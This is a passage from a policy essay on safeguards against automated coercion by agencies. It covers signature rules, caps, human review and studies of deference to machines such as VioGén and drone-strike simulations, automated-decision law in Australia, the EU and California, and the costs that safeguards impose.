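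Requiring a named official to sign each decision could restore some reluctance, because that person can't say the computer decided. The rule does little if one person can sign everything, like the Georgia lawyer who signed debt suits in bulk. With a limit of 20 signatures a day, an official could sign about 4,400 notices in a working year, so the hypothetical agency would need about 20 officials for its 90,000 notices, and each of them could refuse. The evidence that signing makes people more reluctant is weak, though, since most participants in the shock experiments relayed the orders they were given. An AI model that refuses unlawful orders might also add some reluctance, but someone could retrain it to comply.

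When an agency publishes how many coercive acts it carries out and what share were wrong, its officials expect more blame. It should also publish the smallest debt or slightest offence it pursued. It should update its error rate for at least a year, because early figures can mislead, as they did with Britain's child benefit checks. Publication works only if voters mind the mistakes, and a high count may win a minister praise when most voters dislike the people affected.

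### Caps and expiry dates

A cap limits the number of coercive acts regardless of what each one costs. If the invented agency could act on only 10,000 cases a year and chose the most valuable, it would pursue the same cases it pursued before it had the machine, but for $1 million instead of $9 million. But an agency that wants a good record might pick the easiest cases instead, and a fixed cap lets more offenders escape when offences rise.

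An expiry date, like those New York's legislature sets for speed cameras, forces legislators to decide again whether to allow a machine once they know how it has worked. The date is useless if nobody has to produce evidence by then, as with Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras. A stricter law would end a programme automatically unless an independent evaluation had been published by that date.

### How often reviewers defer

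The most common safeguard is human review, in which a person checks a machine's finding before it takes effect. It adds little to the cost of acting. If a reviewer on $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each case, the hypothetical agency's threshold rises from $100 to $120, and it still sends 88,000 notices. The value of review therefore depends mainly on how many of the 22,000 wrongful notices reviewers catch.

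*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated decisions about drone strikes. The 135 participants in the first experiment saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58% of the time and reversed the decision to kill or spare 62% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. Participants who had first answered "enemy" changed their minds more readily than those who had first answered "civilian", so the robot was more effective at dissuading people from a strike than at persuading them to carry one out.

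A more recent experiment found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. In the easier rounds, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. The AI's advice was wrong in about half of all trials in those rounds. When it was wrong, civilians followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

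Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure, which would mean that people distrust machines far more than they defer to them, is probably too high. The number of trials analyzed is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easy round with AI advice. In that case, many participants would already have agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

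One important difference between the two experiments is whether people could check the answer. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide. In the drone simulation, the marking had disappeared, so participants had only their memory and the robot's assessment. A caseworker who sees only a risk score is in much the same position as the drone participants.

Replacing the machine with a human adviser might not help. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. The study had no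 group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

### Reviewers at work

Police in Spain use software, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer more violence from a partner or former partner. Officers can overrule it, but they accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure from a 2014 study. A judicial review examined 98 killings, and the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

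Neither figure proves that officers defer blindly. Officers would be right to accept 95% of the scores if 95% were correct. And if most women receive low scores, many of the women killed will have had low scores even if the software is good. To judge the officers, one would need to know how many of the wrong scores they corrected. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a machine were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

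Evidence from courts is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect of the scores on the main outcomes. If judges decide much as they did before, they are not deferring to the scores, but this doesn't show that they would catch mistakes in them.

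Correcting a finding may not stop others from using it against the person. Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose parole. An agency that accepts a correction should keep the old finding out of later decisions or show the correction beside it.

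### Time and workload

Experts, too, sometimes defer to machines when they shouldn't, and time pressure may make the resulting errors worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important cut-off to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent (about 7% of assessments either way), but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

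Reviewing cases all day may harm a reviewer's judgment more than a short time limit does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that reviewers may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. People may not notice until something goes badly wrong.

Military targeting shows how far the workload can grow. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American unit using Maven, an AI system that helps find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. If both handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller team would have had about 100 times as many to consider.

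As AI improves, it will make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wrongly deferred to a machine more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### When review works

Reviewers do best when they know the work and have a reason to get it right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of excessive deference in nine studies and no such evidence in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Five of the nine tested online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it, for example by asking them to judge whether a stranger would reoffend. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how often trained officials defer, though officials also face quotas that few laboratory studies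 include.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for meaningful review. Reviewers must know that they may overrule the machine, and their training should include cases the machine got wrong. Overruling it should not hurt their careers, for example by lowering their output against a performance target. When they decide, they also need to see the machine's confidence level and what it can't assess.

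Another safeguard is giving reviewers the power to settle the case themselves. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some automated decisions in Australia can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If the fault is in the system's rules, the second result will probably be the same.

An agency can test its reviewers by slipping known false cases into their normal work. If they catch 20 out of 100, its review misses about four mistakes in five. The test costs little, and it measures how often reviewers catch mistakes, while an acceptance rate like VioGén's measures only how often they agree with the system.

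### What the law requires

Australia promised new rules after Robodebt but has not passed them. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that need discretion, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still developing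 its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Existing law sets some limits. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) explains that a system needs express authority from Parliament before it can make administrative decisions under legislation. Parliament has often given that authority. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances in primary legislation, some without any safeguards.

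Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* on 20 October that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to follow social security policy. The department promised changes to the system and better staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the department had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

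The European Union has passed detailed rules but postponed them. Its AI Act treats many systems used in law enforcement as high-risk, along with those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. People with suitable training and authority must oversee these systems and be able to overrule them. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 and gave older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030. The stated reason is that technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

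Even when fully in force, the Act would probably not cover another Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as averaging someone's income.

Since 2018, EU data protection law has limited decisions made solely by software. The limit covers welfare agencies as well as firms, but it has exceptions, such as when another law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A separate directive sets a similar limit for police. An agency can avoid the limit by adding a human reviewer, but only if the review is real, as Uber's case in Amsterdam showed. The Platform Work Directive's stricter rule protects only people who work through apps. The proposal to loosen the data protection rules had not become law by July 2026, when Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement had delayed a vote by governments.

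California has one of the more demanding laws on police equipment. Since 2022, police have needed approval from an elected body, at a public meeting, before they can buy or use equipment that the law classes as military, including drones and ground robots. They must publish a yearly report on how they used it, what it cost and what complaints they received, and the elected body must vote on whether to renew its approval. The process also exposes proposals to public anger before anyone uses the equipment, as happened before San Francisco's reversal on deadly robots. The law leaves the decision to elected officials, so a city that wants armed robots can still have them.

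### The case against added cost

Making coercion more expensive protects guilty people as well as innocent ones. When compensation raises the invented agency's threshold from $100 to $400, the agency drops 30,000 notices. At an error rate of 25%, 22,500 of those would have been correct. If the notices were for dangerous driving, some people would die because the agency did not send them. A safeguard that improves accuracy, such as the $50 check, loses far fewer correct notices than one that only raises the cost of each notice.

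Delay can also hurt the people whom coercion is meant to protect. A woman who reports a violent partner may need a restraining order that night, before police can prove much. The Star, citing Spain's interior ministry, reported that about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk later reported further harm. Requiring stronger evidence before police act would leave more women exposed to such harm. In emergencies, legislators could let police act first but have the order expire after a few days unless police prove their case in court.

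Human judgement is not always the safer check. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A safeguard that applies only to machines may push institutions back to harsher methods. If a court makes electronic monitoring too expensive, judges may send more defendants to jail. If police can't send a robot to an armed man without waiting weeks for approval, they will send officers with guns. Lenders in Uganda who couldn't lock a borrower's home solar system might stop lending to poor families.

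Legislators can reduce this risk by attaching the cost to the coercive act instead of the machine, so that a wrongful notice costs the agency $1,200 whether software or a caseworker sent it. This would also deter justified acts. If an agency still did everything by hand, at $900 a case with 5% of its acts wrong, its threshold would rise to $960. It would act on 4,000 cases instead of 10,000, and 5,700 of the 6,000 it dropped would have been justified.
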